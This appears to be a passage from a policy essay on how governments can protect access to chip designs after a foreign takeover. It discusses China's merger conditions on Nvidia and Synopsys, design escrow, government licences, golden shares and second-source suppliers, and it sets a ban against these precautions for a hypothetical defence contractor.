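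Nvidia's customers in China noticed the missing chips at once but still did not receive them. Calcalist reported that Chinese law allows fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue. If that means worldwide revenue, Nvidia's fine could reach about $13 billion, but the company still could not lawfully have shipped the chips. The regulator also waited more than two years after the ban to investigate, and it announced its finding during trade talks with the United States. The condition gave Beijing a way to pressure Nvidia later, which may have been valuable, but it did not protect supply. The right to build up stocks was more useful, because a customer that had already bought a year's worth of chips could keep them.

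China may have found a partial answer to this problem. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, said that Nvidia's top lawyer had disclosed an agreement not to move "key technology back to the United States". According to Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026), CBS News reported that Nvidia had pledged to keep critical Mellanox technology in Israel. Nvidia declined to comment on Moolenaar's claim, and it is unclear whether the pledge was one of the secret conditions or still applies.

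A promise about location is meant to keep the technology outside the jurisdiction of the owner's government, as Hauser wanted for Arm's designs, without requiring the owner to disobey that government. It can only partly succeed, because American export rules also apply to some foreign products.

China asked for similar assurances in July 2025, when it approved chip software company Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, an American maker of engineering simulation software. The companies had to honour their existing contracts with Chinese customers, renew them on request, and continue to supply on fair terms. The approval came less than two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on sales of chip design software to China. The promises would not have kept the software available during that ban, because Synopsys would still have had to obey it.

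Conditions like these are becoming standard in China. *蛇年回顾* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May's review of 2025, found that China's merger conditions that year focused on continuity of supply, market access and terms no worse than before. Such conditions give Chinese customers some protection against an owner that wants to favour its own products, but very little if the US government restricts supply.

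### Protection that does not rely on the owner's promise

A government can also arrange protection in advance so that it needs less help from the owner later. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Measure | What it protects against | Who enforces it | If the owner's government orders a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the design in escrow | Loss of design files and of the means to repair them | The company holding the copy, and the courts | Uncertain if the copy still has to change hands |
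| Licence held by the government | Expired permission, or refusal of a new use | The government and its own courts | The right survives at home, but foreign factories may refuse to make the chip |
| Golden share | Closing a team, moving engineers or selling the licensing business | The government, through company law | Cannot cancel the order |
| Second source | Refusal or neglect of future designs | The government, through its contract with the new supplier | Works if the new supplier is outside that government's reach |

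In escrow, a neutral company holds a copy of the design and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as 60 days without technical support. Software buyers have used escrow for decades. Merrow would need the readable code for its core, the tests, the documentation and the list of known faults. It would also need engineers who had practised with these files, because a team opening them for the first time in an emergency might take months to understand them.

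Escrow creates a security risk because spies could steal the extra copy. An American order could also interfere with the release, since an escrow company might face penalties for handing over a design that contains American technology. The government could avoid that problem by taking its own copy before it approves the sale.

Merrow also needs permission to use the files. A buyer could grant the British government a permanent licence that lets any defence contractor manufacture, alter and repair the core. The Patents Act 1977 already lets the government use patented inventions for defence without the owner's consent, in return for compensation. But that power does not cover the copyright in the design code or require the owner to hand over the code. A negotiated licence and a copy of the design would solve most of Merrow's problems with its existing core, but would not provide a faster one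 for the planned upgrade.

A golden share gives a government a veto over a list of company decisions. The United States took one in U.S. Steel when it let Nippon Steel buy the company in 2025. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying steel slabs to its mill at Granite City, Illinois, after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto. With a golden share in Arm, a British minister could stop its owner from closing the team that maintains a core in army equipment. But the minister could not use the veto to make the team do good work or design something new.

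European law allows golden shares if governments keep them narrow. In 2002 the CJEU accepted Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because they protected energy supplies, covered specific decisions, and left the companies free to challenge a veto in court. A year later it ruled against Britain's much broader powers over the airport operator BAA. A golden share in a processor licensor would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only decisions that affect essential equipment.

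Of the four options, only paying for a second source can provide new designs. In the early 1980s IBM wanted more than one supplier for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel agreed to let AMD make it too. Intel later refused to hand over the design of a newer processor, the 386. AMD's engineers designed their own version, which went on sale in 1991, so customers had a substitute three years before the legal dispute ended in 1994.

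A government today could pay for Merrow's move to RISC-V, or pay another company to maintain a suitable core. Merrow would be safer from US government action if that company employed its engineers outside the United States and could manufacture without American tools, which is still difficult for advanced chips. The main drawbacks are the cost and the years of work, so a government has to start long before it needs the result.

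### A ban and its alternatives

By the earlier rough guesses for a missile with a 20-year life, the risk that Washington causes a long stoppage is 5% if a ban keeps Arm with SoftBank and 7.5% if Nvidia buys it. If the government allows the purchase but takes precautions that make half of the long stoppages harmless, the risk of a harmful one falls to 3.75%. The precautions leave less risk than a ban if they make more than a third of the long stoppages harmless.

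A government can also do both, which reduces the risk to 2.5%. The ban then removes only 1.25 percentage points, and a minister has to decide whether that is worth stopping a sale that may have other benefits. A supply promise alone would not reduce any of these figures, because they count only stoppages that Washington orders, but it might still do a great deal to prevent neglect.

A ban takes effect immediately, while a second source may take five years to set up. It also spares officials decades of checking whether the owner has kept its word. A ban is also safer if the buyer refuses to hand over the designs, or if nobody can say which equipment needs them.

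A ban does not improve the current owner's behaviour. SoftBank's promises to Britain expired in September 2021 and had never covered supply, so blocking Nvidia would have left British customers with only their existing contracts. A government has the most bargaining power while a buyer is waiting for approval, and it loses that power if it blocks the sale. It could instead withhold approval until it has the design files, a permanent licence and money from the buyer towards a second source.
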